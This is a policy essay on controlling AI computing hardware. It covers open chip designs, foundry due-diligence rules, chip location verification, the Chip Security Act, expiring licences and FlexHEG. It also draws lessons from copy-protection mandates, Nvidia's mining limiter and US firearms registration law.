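The CVA6 core runs at 50 million cycles a second on a common FPGA board. ETH Zurich's Basilisk chip, made on a 130-nanometre process with open design tools, runs it at 62 million. The core has reached 1.7 billion on a 22-nanometre process. The published design is much the same each time, so nearly all the difference comes from manufacturing.

The table compares several chips by TPP, the score in the export rules, calculated from their designers' published figures.

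| Chip | TPP | Number needed to match one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| CVA6 on an FPGA board | 0.0064 | 1,050,000 |
| Basilisk (130 nm) | 0.0079 | 845,000 |
| Occamy, ETH Zurich research chip (12 nm) | 49 | 136 |
| AMD Alveo U250, a data-centre FPGA | 266 | 25 |
| Tenstorrent Blackhole, commercial RISC-V chip (6 nm) | about 6,200 | 1.1 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1 |

Basilisk would take about 96 years to do the AI work that the gaming card does in an hour, assuming it had enough memory. If all thousand chips from a $7,000 run were as fast as Basilisk, together they would have about a thousandth of the card's arithmetic speed. The Alveo does far better when its owner configures it as a large array of multipliers, but it cost about $13,000 at launch, against $1,999 for the RTX 5090. It also uses multipliers that AMD built into the silicon, and it is made in an advanced factory in Taiwan.

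Occamy is the strongest university example in this comparison. It has 432 RISC-V cores and most of its design is public, although its memory connections are commercial products and GlobalFoundries made the chip. It comes much closer to the gaming card on the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use, reaching about half the card's speed. Blackhole shows that RISC-V chips can be fast, but its maker keeps parts of the design private and has TSMC manufacture it.

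Open chip designs don't make limits on AI hardware futile, but they do weaken laws that require manufacturers to lock every device. A government would have trouble stopping people from building slow, unlocked computers, and even a 50-megahertz computer is fast enough for writing documents, encrypting messages and copying files.

### Checking what factories make

Officials have concentrated on factories because a chip's speed depends on the factory that makes it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why officials stopped relying on what customers say about their chips. Contracts can forbid a factory to examine a customer's design file, and even with the file, the factory may struggle to tell how the finished chip will perform. But factories know which process they used and can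 estimate the number of transistors.

Under the resulting rule, a factory has to presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below is a restricted data-centre chip. A vetted designer can overcome that presumption, and so can a trusted packaging company that confirms the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The estimated transistor count is the area of silicon multiplied by the number of transistors the process can fit into each square millimetre. A 200-square-millimetre university chip, made on a process that fits 30 million per square millimetre, counts as having 6 billion, well under the limit. The original list of approved designers had 33 companies and no universities.

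The rule was a response to a large failure. Huawei had been under strict US export controls since 2020, but in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found that TSMC had made a key part of Huawei's Ascend AI processors. Sophgo, a Chinese design company, had ordered about $500 million of wafers as if they were for its own products, and Huawei obtained millions of the parts, according to a letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026). Sophgo also makes RISC-V processors, but RISC-V played no part in the deception. Huawei had a proprietary AI design but lacked a factory to make it.

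The letter also warned that the rule's legal basis was uncertain, because its worldwide licence requirement had first appeared in the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule settled this by requiring a licence anywhere in the world when factories or packaging companies transfer certain advanced chips whose designers are neither approved nor authorised, as Holland & Knight explain. Companies based outside a list of favoured countries can't count as authorised, which immediately affects designers in Israel. The rule also gives factories fewer ways to clear such designers' chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A small company can still download a processor design freely, but it may now need US government approval before TSMC can deliver a modern chip based on it.

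### Older factories and China

The presumption doesn't cover chips made on processes larger than 16 nanometres, but some of those chips are useful for AI. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, from 2015, used a 28-nanometre process and did 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 736. Nine of them would match the arithmetic speed of an RTX 5090 and use only slightly more power. They would run most current AI models far more slowly than the RTX 5090, because each could read only 34 gigabytes a second from its memory, compared with the card's 1,792. Google also designed them to run finished models, not to train new ones.

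A 12-nanometre process is enough to make chips for training. Nvidia's V100, a 12-nanometre chip from 2017, has a TPP of 2,000, about an eighth of an H100's. Judged by arithmetic speed alone, 100,000 V100s could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B in about 100 days. Real training would take longer because the V100s have slower links and smaller memories, and it would use over three times as much electricity as it would on H100s. Making the silicon would be the easy part. If half the chips on each wafer worked, 100,000 would take a little over 3,000 wafers, and a factory that starts 30,000 wafers a month could start that many in about three days.

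An individual couldn't do this, and a university would need a willing factory and a very large budget. China could, because its largest chipmaker, SMIC, has produced 14-nanometre chips since 2019 and later reached 7 nanometres using imported machines. American officials can restrict SMIC's supplies of machines and parts, but they can't make it screen its Chinese customers. Xataka reports that StarFive, a Chinese company, plans volume production of a 12-nanometre RISC-V server processor between late 2026 and early 2027.

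Quantity has been the harder problem for China. A January 2026 letter from Representative Amo's office (2026) stated that China could not yet produce the advanced chips its AI industry needed. The signatories opposed selling the H200 to China, so they had a reason to stress the shortage, but other evidence also suggested one. Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if all of them had been Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's strongest chip at the time, they would have equalled about 160,000 H100s, less than a tenth of what OpenAI alone was using by the end of the year.

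Controlling factories therefore works well against individuals and small companies, whether or not their designs are open. Against China, it limits the number and efficiency of the chips the country can make. Open designs do help Chinese companies, because those using RISC-V don't need an Arm or Intel licence that Washington could block, and they can share the cost of software with companies worldwide.

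## Rules that build restrictions into the machine

A design mandate applies to the company that makes a computer. A hobbyist can still build a slow, unlocked one from an open design, but almost everyone buys a finished machine. The law has to define which products need the restriction and what they should detect. Somebody also has to control the keys and updates, and owners need a remedy when the machine blocks lawful work. American lawmakers have tried such mandates for film copying, radio scanners and 3D-printed guns. The results have depended largely on how easily a machine can recognise what the law forbids.

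### Copy protection in every digital device

In March 2002 Senator Ernest Hollings introduced a bill that would have put copy protection into nearly every computer. The Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act would have banned the sale of any "digital media device" without an approved security system. The definition included hardware or software that could reproduce copyrighted works in digital form, which covers practically every PC and many ordinary programs. Manufacturers, copyright owners and consumer groups would have had a year to agree on a standard. If they failed, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, would have written one. Intel and other technology companies opposed the bill, and it died without a vote in a committee that Hollings chaired.

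The FCC then issued a narrower rule. In November 2003 it ordered makers of digital television receivers, including tuner cards for PCs, to obey the "broadcast flag", a few bits of data that let a broadcaster forbid redistribution of a programme over the internet. Viewers could still record a flagged programme, but the receiver could pass it on only in protected forms. The broadcast itself stayed unencrypted, so one receiver that ignored the flag could have supplied copies to everybody else. The rule therefore had to cover every receiver and require designs that an ordinary user couldn't modify. This was a problem for people who wrote receivers as free software, because anyone can modify free software.

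A federal appeals court struck down the FCC's broadcast flag rule in May 2005, two months before it was due to take effect. In *American Library Association v. FCC*, the court held that Congress had authorised the FCC to regulate the transmission of programmes, but not what a machine does with them after receiving them. Congress never granted the FCC that power. An agency that tries to regulate how computers work internally is likely to face the same challenge unless a statute clearly authorises it.

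### Radio scanners and banknotes

For radio scanners, the FCC did have a clear statute. Early mobile phones sent calls unencrypted, so anyone with a suitable scanner could listen. A 1992 law required the FCC to stop approving scanners that could receive the mobile-phone frequencies or that a user could easily alter to do so. Manufacture and import of such scanners had to end in April 1994. The restriction cost little to build, since makers only had to leave a gap in the tuning range, and it deprived few owners of a lawful use.

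Older scanners stayed in circulation. In December 1996 a Florida couple used a scanner to record a conference call that included Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House, and in 1999 the FCC made the design rules stricter. Phone companies did more than the rules to prevent eavesdropping when they moved to encrypted digital networks. A USB radio costing about $30 can now tune to the same frequencies, because software on the owner's PC does most of the signal processing, but the listener gets only encrypted data.

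Central banks persuaded companies to restrict copying of banknotes without any general legal mandate. Many colour copiers recognise a pattern of small rings on banknotes and refuse to copy them. In 2003 Adobe added a related check to Photoshop, using a component supplied by a group of central banks. The group didn't tell even Adobe how it worked. The banks' task is unusually easy because they design both the notes and the detector, and hardly anyone needs a high-quality copy. Blocking a legitimate use does little harm, since a designer who wants a banknote in an advertisement can ask the central bank for an image. GIMP, a free image editor, has no such check, so the system mainly stops casual counterfeiters.

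Many colour laser printers also add faint yellow dots that encode the machine's serial number. The dots let investigators trace a page to a printer, but they don't restrict what people can print. Most owners didn't know about the dots until the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, decoded one manufacturer's pattern in 2005.

### 3D printers that refuse gun parts

Two US states have passed laws that could require 3D printers to recognise gun parts, which they would have to do by shape because the parts carry no official mark. New York's governor signed the first on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*, on the trade site 3DPrint.com. A task force led by the state's criminal justice agency will recommend standards, and the state can act against sellers of non-compliant printers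 only after it has adopted those standards as regulations.

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 2047 on 26 September, which would require 3D printers to hold each job until an algorithm had compared the file with firearm blueprints and cleared it. *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (3DPrint.com, 2026) explains that the requirement may never take effect, because it depends on ASTM International, a private standards body, publishing a standard for the technology. From July 2027 the state's Department of Justice must look for one every three months, but it can stop in July 2029. If it finds a standard and decides that the technology is feasible, it has up to 24 months to write the rules, and the sales restriction starts a year after that. So even a standard published in July 2027 might not affect sales until the second half of 2030.

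Lawmakers were right to doubt that the technology was ready. A printer usually receives a list of nozzle movements with no label for the object, and many brackets, tubes and springs resemble some part of a gun. Suppose that one print in 100,000 is a gun part, and a very good detector catches 99% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. Out of ten million prints, it would block 99 gun parts and about 100,000 lawful objects. Someone would have to review appeals, or the printer would need an override that a gun-maker could also use.

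Udinmwen (2026) reports in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* that the law exempts printers people already own. The EFF objects to the law, and Udinmwen lists similar bills in Colorado and Washington as pending.

### How signal delay limits a chip's possible location

Recent proposals for AI chips mostly avoid the recognition problem by checking where the chip is or whether it has permission to run, rather than examining the owner's programs.

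A location check can work as follows. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and because only that chip has the key, another machine nearby can't answer for it. The landmark measures the time between question and answer. No signal travels faster than light, so:

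maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fibre. If a signal from a landmark in Singapore reaches a chip and returns in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, or at most 1,000 if the signal went by fibre. Sanya, on the southern Chinese island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip isn't there or on the Chinese mainland, which is farther away.

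A cheat can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, as long as the key is still inside it. A slow reply shows very little, because the cause may be distance, congestion or an indirect network route. A verifier therefore needs landmarks near the data centres it checks. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. In fibre, that distance adds only about a third of a millisecond to the round trip. This accuracy is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in.

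Nvidia already has software for this purpose. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). On each server, the owner installs an open-source program that sends readings to Nvidia's cloud (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). On the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the tool also checks cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, but it doesn't do this for the H200, which belongs to the older Hopper generation.

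Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or exactly how it will verify locations in an audit, although EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses signal delay. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reports that Nvidia said there was no kill switch when it introduced the service in December 2025. So a smuggler can leave the software off and the chip will keep working. Nvidia would notice only that a chip it had sold was missing from the reports. Even a chip in the right place may be doing work remotely for a customer in Shanghai.

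### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon turn part of this into law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a bill introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, 'Creative' Enforcement* reports that the White House asked officials to explore location checks on advanced chips in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, and that some experts warned a mandate could push trading partners towards chips without them.

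The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's staff were apparently more confident. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, as saying that their reaction in technical talks was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's decision to require its tracking software two weeks later supports his account.

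The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). The version Huizenga (2026) offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, was much more flexible. It would give Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a signal-delay check, a periodic inspection, or a statement from a trusted American company that all its chips are accounted for. Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user.

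The June text covers only products for data centres and leaves out CPUs, gaming cards and any chip inside the United States. It also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a location-based lock or physical changes to the hardware, but it preserves the department's other powers under export law.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises the "periodic" inspections because owners who know the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman also notes that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment. Another requirement has been weakened since the March version that Rehman analysed. In March the final rule had to make companies report chips whose location they couldn't confirm, but in June it only "may" do so. Without such reports, the government might never learn that a chip has stopped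 responding.

Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed, agreed on 3 December to put it in the final defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The measure isn't law yet. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks* says there may be a showdown with President Trump over the chip measures.

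### Licences that expire

A chip that reports its location still runs for whoever has it, but an expiring licence would restrict its use. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity, and the regulator issues the licence as a small, digitally signed file that names the chip and states a limit. The chip's built-in software checks the signature and blocks heavy work once the licence runs out. The owner can carry the file to the machine by hand, so even a computer with no internet connection can be licensed.

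A chip's licence can expire on a set date or after a set number of operations. An owner who controls the chip's clock can set it back, so counting operations is simpler. At its peak rate on 16-bit numbers, an H100 does about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in 30 days. A licence for that many operations would last 60 days at half speed.

Intel has sold server processors with extra circuits that stay off until the owner installs a signed licence for that particular processor. No government has required anything similar for AI chips. The researcher James Petrie argued in 2024 that a firmware update could add expiring licences to existing chips within about a year, and that Nvidia's H100 seemed to have the necessary security features. Petrie warned that someone with physical access to a chip could still attack it, though doing so reliably to thousands of chips would be hard.

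The key that signs licences would be extremely valuable. A thief who copied it could license every chip, and an official who withheld new licences could shut down a hospital's computers or a rival's business. The signing office could also fail, so a sensible system would issue new licences well before the old ones expire.

The US government has tried to divide that kind of power before. The Clipper chip, announced in 1993, encrypted phone calls but let investigators decrypt them with a key split between two government agencies. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption without giving investigators access. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years. Splitting the key made it harder for one agency to abuse it, but didn't persuade buyers to trust the government with it or fix the flaw Blaze found.

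### FlexHEG

The most ambitious design would use a small secure processor to control the AI chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, call it a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A sealed case holds the secure processor, the AI chip and the chip's memory. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through the secure processor, which can read, encrypt or block it. The processor's firmware could limit the total operations in a training run, require a licence for large jobs or enforce safety tests during training.

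FlexHEG's rules are software, and updating them requires signatures from a set number of authorised parties, such as five governments out of eight, so no single government could impose a rule. The chip might have to install an update every three months or stop working, which would let the signers add restrictions that owners never agreed to when they bought the chips. To protect owners, Petrie and colleagues suggest a permanently approved fallback. An owner could always choose this fallback, which could limit only how many chips work together. The code would be public, and the device would send nothing out without the owner's knowledge.

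If somebody opens the case, the device erases its secrets and blows microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip. In a cluster of 16,384 chips worth $30,000 each, false alarms on one chip in a thousand each year would destroy about 16 chips, or nearly $500,000 of equipment.

FlexHEG was still at the research stage when Petrie and colleagues described it. They were building a demonstration from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, but it wouldn't meet all of their security requirements. They were confident that some version was feasible and expected development to take several years, but they didn't know whether it could resist a determined state without making chips much slower or more expensive. Checking a chip's location by signal delay needs far less new engineering, which helps explain why Congress started with location.

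### Nvidia's mining limiter

FlexHEG's more detailed rules depend on knowing what a program is doing. In 2021, Nvidia tried to detect and slow one kind of program on millions of graphics cards. Miners of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, were buying gaming cards during a shortage, and Nvidia wanted to leave more for gamers and sell miners a separate product. Mining meant repeating a set calculation until the result met a target, which graphics cards did well. The RTX 3060, which went on sale that February, detected signs of this calculation and ran it at about half speed. The driver, the card's firmware and the chip authenticated one another to stop users from substituting modified software.

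Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver without the full restriction. It extended the limiter to other new cards in May 2021. By late summer, however, mining programs could recover about 70% of normal speed, and by May 2022 they could reach full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022 for unrelated reasons, and Nvidia removed the limiter in October.

Detecting Ethereum mining was easier than detecting AI training. Every Ethereum miner had to do the same published calculation, because the network would reject any other result. AI developers can change their model designs, number formats and training methods and still get a useful model. Nvidia also controlled the chip, the firmware and the driver, yet miners got around its restriction within 15 months.

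A government would have some advantages over Nvidia, because it could punish people who sold programs that defeated the limiter and inspect large data centres, which have more to lose than someone mining at home. It might also accept a restriction that some people got around if it aimed to delay most users for a year. But gaming cards sold well above list prices throughout 2021, so there is little sign that even a year's delay helped gamers much.

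### Whether a chip can refuse AI training

Critics of strict chip controls argue that AI chips are harder to monitor than uranium. Uranium is used mainly for bombs and electricity, so inspectors can track the fuel without monitoring what anyone does with the electricity. An AI chip may be training a language model, simulating a protein or rendering a film, and inspectors can tell which only by looking at the work itself. The critics say that no known technique can identify the dangerous jobs while keeping everyone else's work private, and that trying to do so would give somebody enormous power over computing.

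The technical part of this objection is strong. All of these jobs multiply large tables of numbers, and even games now use small neural networks to sharpen their pictures, so a card that blocked all neural networks would also be worse at games. Training has some recognisable patterns, such as repeatedly updating the same weights, but a developer who knows what the detector looks for can change them. Inspectors could instead check large training runs afterwards. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights for this purpose. This would require data centres to cooperate and wouldn't stop a run in progress.

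A chip doesn't have to detect AI training if its hardware is poorly suited to it. Large-scale training needs fast links between chips, while a game usually runs on one card. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security suggested a similar design, with sealed groups of up to 256 chips and slow connections to the outside. The proposal called Plan A also relies on redesigned consumer chips.

Limiting the links between groups of chips to one gigabyte a second would slow the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B more than a hundredfold. Its 16,384 chips would form 64 groups of 256, which would need to combine their corrections to the model's 405 billion weights after each training step. At two bytes per weight, that is 810 gigabytes, which would take 13 and a half minutes to send once. Meta's cluster finished a whole step in roughly six seconds.

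But developers can exchange corrections less often. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small language models on eight separate groups of processors that shared results once every 500 steps, with little or no loss of quality. If that worked as well for Llama, each group would compute for 50 minutes and then spend 13 and a half minutes communicating. The slowdown would fall from a hundredfold to about 27%. The method may work less well at some sizes, but a regulator couldn't safely count on that.

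Slow memory would hinder people who run finished models, because a chip has to read nearly all of an ordinary model's weights to produce each word or piece of a word for one user. A model that takes up 8 gigabytes could produce at most about 224 pieces a second on an RTX 5090, which reads 1,792 gigabytes a second, and about 12 on a card limited to 100 gigabytes a second. But games need fast memory too. Even the mid-range RTX 5070 reads 672 gigabytes a second, so a limit tight enough to matter for AI would ruin the card for gamers.

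Smaller sealed groups would be harder to get around. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 6.5 terabytes for a model of Llama's size. A group of 256 H100s has about 20 terabytes and can hold the whole model, but a group of eight has only 0.64 terabytes. Developers would have to split each copy of the model across several groups of eight and send data between them during every step, so sharing corrections every 500 steps would no longer be enough. Games would run as before, and so would scientific programs that fit on eight chips. A larger weather simulation might still run acceptably because it mostly exchanges data along the edges of neighbouring regions, but a simulation that needs results from every chip at every step could slow down as badly as AI training.

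## Licensing and registering owners: what firearms law shows

A government can track who owns a computer instead of regulating its design. The United States has kept a register of certain guns since 1934 and has regulated ordinary gun sales through licensed dealers since 1968. Since 1986 it has also barred civilians from buying newly made machine guns. Guns are a useful comparison for processors because millions of people lawfully own guns, hobbyists build them from parts, and courts have had to decide which component counts as the gun.

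### The tax and register of 1934

The National Firearms Act of 1934 covered machine guns, silencers, and short-barreled rifles and shotguns. Congress used its power to tax, but its real aim was to discourage or end the trade in gangsters' weapons, according to *National Firearms Act*, a short history by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, which enforces federal gun law. The tax on a sale was $200, which was the average price of a machine gun at the time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Firearms Act and P.L. 119-21* (2025). The tax therefore doubled what a buyer paid. At the same rate, the tax on a $30,000 AI chip would be $30,000.

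The $200 tax set in 1934 would be about $4,800 in 2025 money, according to Reason's *Gun Rights Groups Welcome the Demise of Illogical and Constitutionally Dubious Federal Firearm Taxes*. Congress left it at $200, so inflation removed about 96% of the burden. Applications to make or buy silencers, short-barrelled guns and some other concealable weapons rose from about 304,000 in 2016 to 810,000 in 2025, according to an ATF rule in the Federal Register (2026). A fixed performance limit on computers, by contrast, becomes stricter over time because processors get faster.

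The buyer also needed ATF's approval before taking the gun home. The application included fingerprints and a photograph, and the buyer had to notify the local police. ATF then entered the gun in a central register. The Act's definition of a transfer includes leasing and lending, and its definition of making a gun includes putting one together or altering it. Under a processor law with the same definitions, a cloud company that rents out servers by the hour would need approval for every customer, and somebody who added a second graphics card to a PC might need permission first. A law on processors would have to define "transfer" and "make" much more narrowly.

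In July 2025 Congress cut the tax to zero for everything except machine guns and "destructive devices", such as grenades, but left the register in place. A Senate amendment printed in the Congressional Record (2025) later that month would instead have raised the $200 tax to $4,709. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas, James Wesley Hendrix, ruled that the registration rules for the untaxed weapons were unconstitutional, because Congress had justified them only as a way to collect a tax that no longer existed. *Federal Judge Blocks ATF Enforcement of NFA Registry* (2026), from the gun-rights site AmmoLand, reports that Hendrix contrasted the Act with the Gun Control Act of 1968, which refers explicitly to interstate commerce.

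The register listed more than 6.4 million silencers by then, according to AP's *Texas judge rules that law regulating firearm suppressors and some guns can't be enforced* (2026). The Justice Department chose not to appeal, and on 9 October ATF stopped enforcing the rules against anyone, as CBS News' *DOJ says it won't enforce provisions of 1934 firearms law* reports. Dealers still have to run background checks, and machine guns are still taxed and registered, according to El Cronista's *ATF suspends federal registration requirements for silencers and certain firearms* (2026). A chip register that Congress attached to a tax could lose its legal basis in the same way if a later Congress repealed the tax. Basing the register on the power over interstate commerce from the start would be safer.

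### Dealers, serial numbers and background checks

The Gun Control Act of 1968, with later additions, covers ordinary guns too. The Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) lists the main duties. Importers, manufacturers and dealers must have federal licences and keep records of their sales. Manufacturers and importers must mark each gun with a serial number, and dealers must run a background check before handing a gun to a private buyer.

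The federal government has no list of everyone who owns an ordinary gun, and since 1986 Congress has forbidden ATF to create one. When police find a gun at a crime scene, ATF asks the manufacturer which wholesaler received it, then asks the wholesaler which shop bought it, and the shop looks up the buyer. The trace often ends there, because federal law doesn't make private owners keep records when they resell.

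This system would transfer to AI chips fairly easily. Manufacturers already put serial numbers on them, and sellers keep invoices. If investigators found a server in a smuggler's warehouse, they could follow the records to the last licensed seller, and the government would not need a list of every owner.

The background check is harder to apply to computers. A gun dealer checks for specific facts that disqualify the buyer, such as a felony conviction, and nobody has written a comparable list for computer buyers. Chip sellers could check names against the Entity List, which would help stop illegal exports. But a person who intends to misuse an AI model may have no record, and companies, which buy most AI chips, can get a clean record by registering under a new name.

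### The freeze on new machine guns

In 1986 Congress banned civilians from owning any machine gun not lawfully owned before 19 May of that year. Existing owners kept theirs and could sell them to approved buyers. The House had voted for the ban in April, so manufacturers had several weeks to register as many guns as they could before President Reagan signed the bill.

In 2016, responding to a public-records request, ATF put the number of machine guns that civilians could still buy and sell at about 176,000. That number can hardly grow, even if more people want one. There is no official record of prices, so the evidence comes from dealers' advertisements and auctions. An M16 rifle cost roughly $1,000 new in the mid-1980s, and a transferable one now often sells for $30,000 to $40,000. A price of $35,000 means an increase of about 9% a year for 40 years, or roughly twelvefold in total after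 inflation. The MAC-10, a crude submachine gun that once cost a few hundred dollars, now sells for around $10,000.

The freeze has kept lawful machine guns rare and expensive without taking any from their owners. It has done less to stop cheap substitutes. Criminals can convert a pistol to automatic fire with an illegal part about the size of a coin. Law enforcement recovered 5,454 of these parts between 2017 and 2021, more than six times as many as in the previous five years. People who couldn't buy new AI chips could legally use gaming cards instead.

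If Congress froze the number of AI chips in private hands, the gains would go to whoever already owned the most, mainly a few large cloud companies. Processors usually lose value within years because faster ones replace them. A freeze would end competition from newer chips at home, so old chips could become more valuable, as the M16 did.

But chips wear out. A machine gun's registered part, the receiver, can last for generations, and its owner can replace nearly everything attached to it, whereas nobody can repair a dead processor this way. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from their memory. If each of those had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of its chips a year at that rate, and half in a little over seven years. Some of the chips probably worked again after a restart, so the true loss would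 be slower. Even so, a freeze on AI chips would gradually become a ban unless the law allowed replacements. If owners could replace each dead chip with a faster one, total computing power would keep rising, so the law would have to limit performance rather than the number of chips.

### When a box of parts is a gun

The 1968 Act treats a gun's frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism, as a firearm by itself. Sellers tried to avoid the Act by selling kits with nearly finished frames. Police asked ATF to trace about 1,600 home-made guns without serial numbers in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 ATF extended the rules to kits that a buyer could readily complete, and manufacturers sued.

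The Supreme Court upheld the 2022 rule by seven votes to two in March 2025. The Court's main example was a pistol kit called "Buy Build Shoot". A person who had never seen the kit made a working gun from it in 21 minutes, with common tools and YouTube videos. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that people often name manufactured things by their purpose even before they are finished, as when somebody who buys a table from IKEA calls it a table while it's still in the box. The Act also counts starter pistols as weapons, and converting one to fire bullets takes about as much work as finishing the kit.

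Gorsuch accepted that this reasoning stops applying at some point, just as a heap of sand stops being a heap if somebody keeps removing grains, but the Court didn't decide where that point is. ATF agreed that the definition of a weapon didn't cover triggers or barrels sold on their own. In August 2026 another Texas judge, Reed O'Connor, ruled that the same rule was unconstitutionally vague, because ATF weighed eight factors and never told people when a piece of plastic became a gun. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide* (2026) reports that the order protects only the company Defense Distributed and members of one gun-rights group.

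Deciding which part to regulate is easier for a single AI chip than for a gun. The processor is the obvious equivalent of a gun's receiver, and nobody can finish a half-made processor with a drill. High-bandwidth memory is added to the same package at the factory, so a law could register the packaged chip and ignore circuit boards, power supplies and ordinary memory. It shouldn't exempt unmounted chips, as the January 2026 tariff does, because chips bought by American companies that assemble their own boards would then go unregistered. Workshops that refit gaming cards with extra memory are harder to cover. The upgrade lets a card run larger models, but a law based on TPP would ignore it because extra memory doesn't change that score.

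Clusters are much harder to define. AmmoLand's *ATF Revised Machine Gun Definition Does Not Go Far Enough* (2026) quotes the federal definition of a machine gun, which includes any combination of parts from which somebody could assemble one, if a single person has them all. An internet café might have 40 gaming PCs on one network, each with an RTX 5090, and their combined peak arithmetic would equal that of about 17 H100s. Under a similar definition of an AI cluster, the café's owner would have one without ever having trained a model.

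Gorsuch's reasoning wouldn't settle the café's case, because it relied on the pistol kit having an obvious purpose. The café's computers are for games but could do almost anything else. Asking how quickly the owner could convert them wouldn't help either, since a hobbyist with free software can split an AI model across several PCs in an evening. Lawmakers would have to choose a quantity above which the law covers a collection of processors, as several proposed caps on chips do.

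### Registering what people already own

The 1934 Act originally required people to register covered guns they already had. An owner who did so might be confessing to a crime, because the Treasury could pass the information to state prosecutors. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968) the Supreme Court held that this violated the right against self-incrimination. Congress then dropped the requirement, and according to ATF the Act has since given people no way to register a gun they already possess. Most owners of processors would have nothing to confess, but an individual with smuggled chips could raise the same defence. A company with smuggled chips might also not register them, but it couldn't use this defence, because in American law only individuals have the right against self-incrimination.

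Other governments have told owners of lawful guns to register them. Nobody knows how many guns there were, so the share registered is uncertain, sometimes highly so.

| Register | Registered | Estimated total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, assault weapons (deadline January 2014) | about 50,000 | 100,000 to 400,000 | 13% to 50% |
| New York, assault weapons (deadline April 2014) | 44,485 | about 1 million | about 4% |
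| Canada, all guns (2011) | about 7.8 million | 7.9 million to 12.7 million | 61% to 99% |

The Connecticut range is based on estimates the *Hartford Courant* reported in February 2014. New York's total comes from the gun industry, which opposed the law and had a reason to choose a high number. Even if the true total were half as large, the share would be only 9%. Canada's lower total comes from a government survey around 2000, and the higher one is an estimate for 2017 from the Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva.

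The federal government tried something similar in 2023 with pistols fitted with stabilising braces, attachments that let people fire them from the shoulder. According to ATF, owners who wanted to keep such a pistol unchanged had until 31 May to apply to register it. ATF had estimated that there were about three million of these pistols, and it received about 255,000 applications. Owners could also comply by removing the brace, so these figures don't give a compliance rate. A court later threw out the rule.

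Canada probably got a better result partly because its law covered ordinary hunting rifles and let owners who registered go on using and selling them. Connecticut and New York required owners to register guns that the states had just banned from sale, and many owners suspected that confiscation would come next. In December 2012, a local newspaper in New York had also published a map of pistol permit holders' names and addresses. Owners of gaming cards would be more likely to register if they trusted the government to let them keep the cards and to keep their details private.

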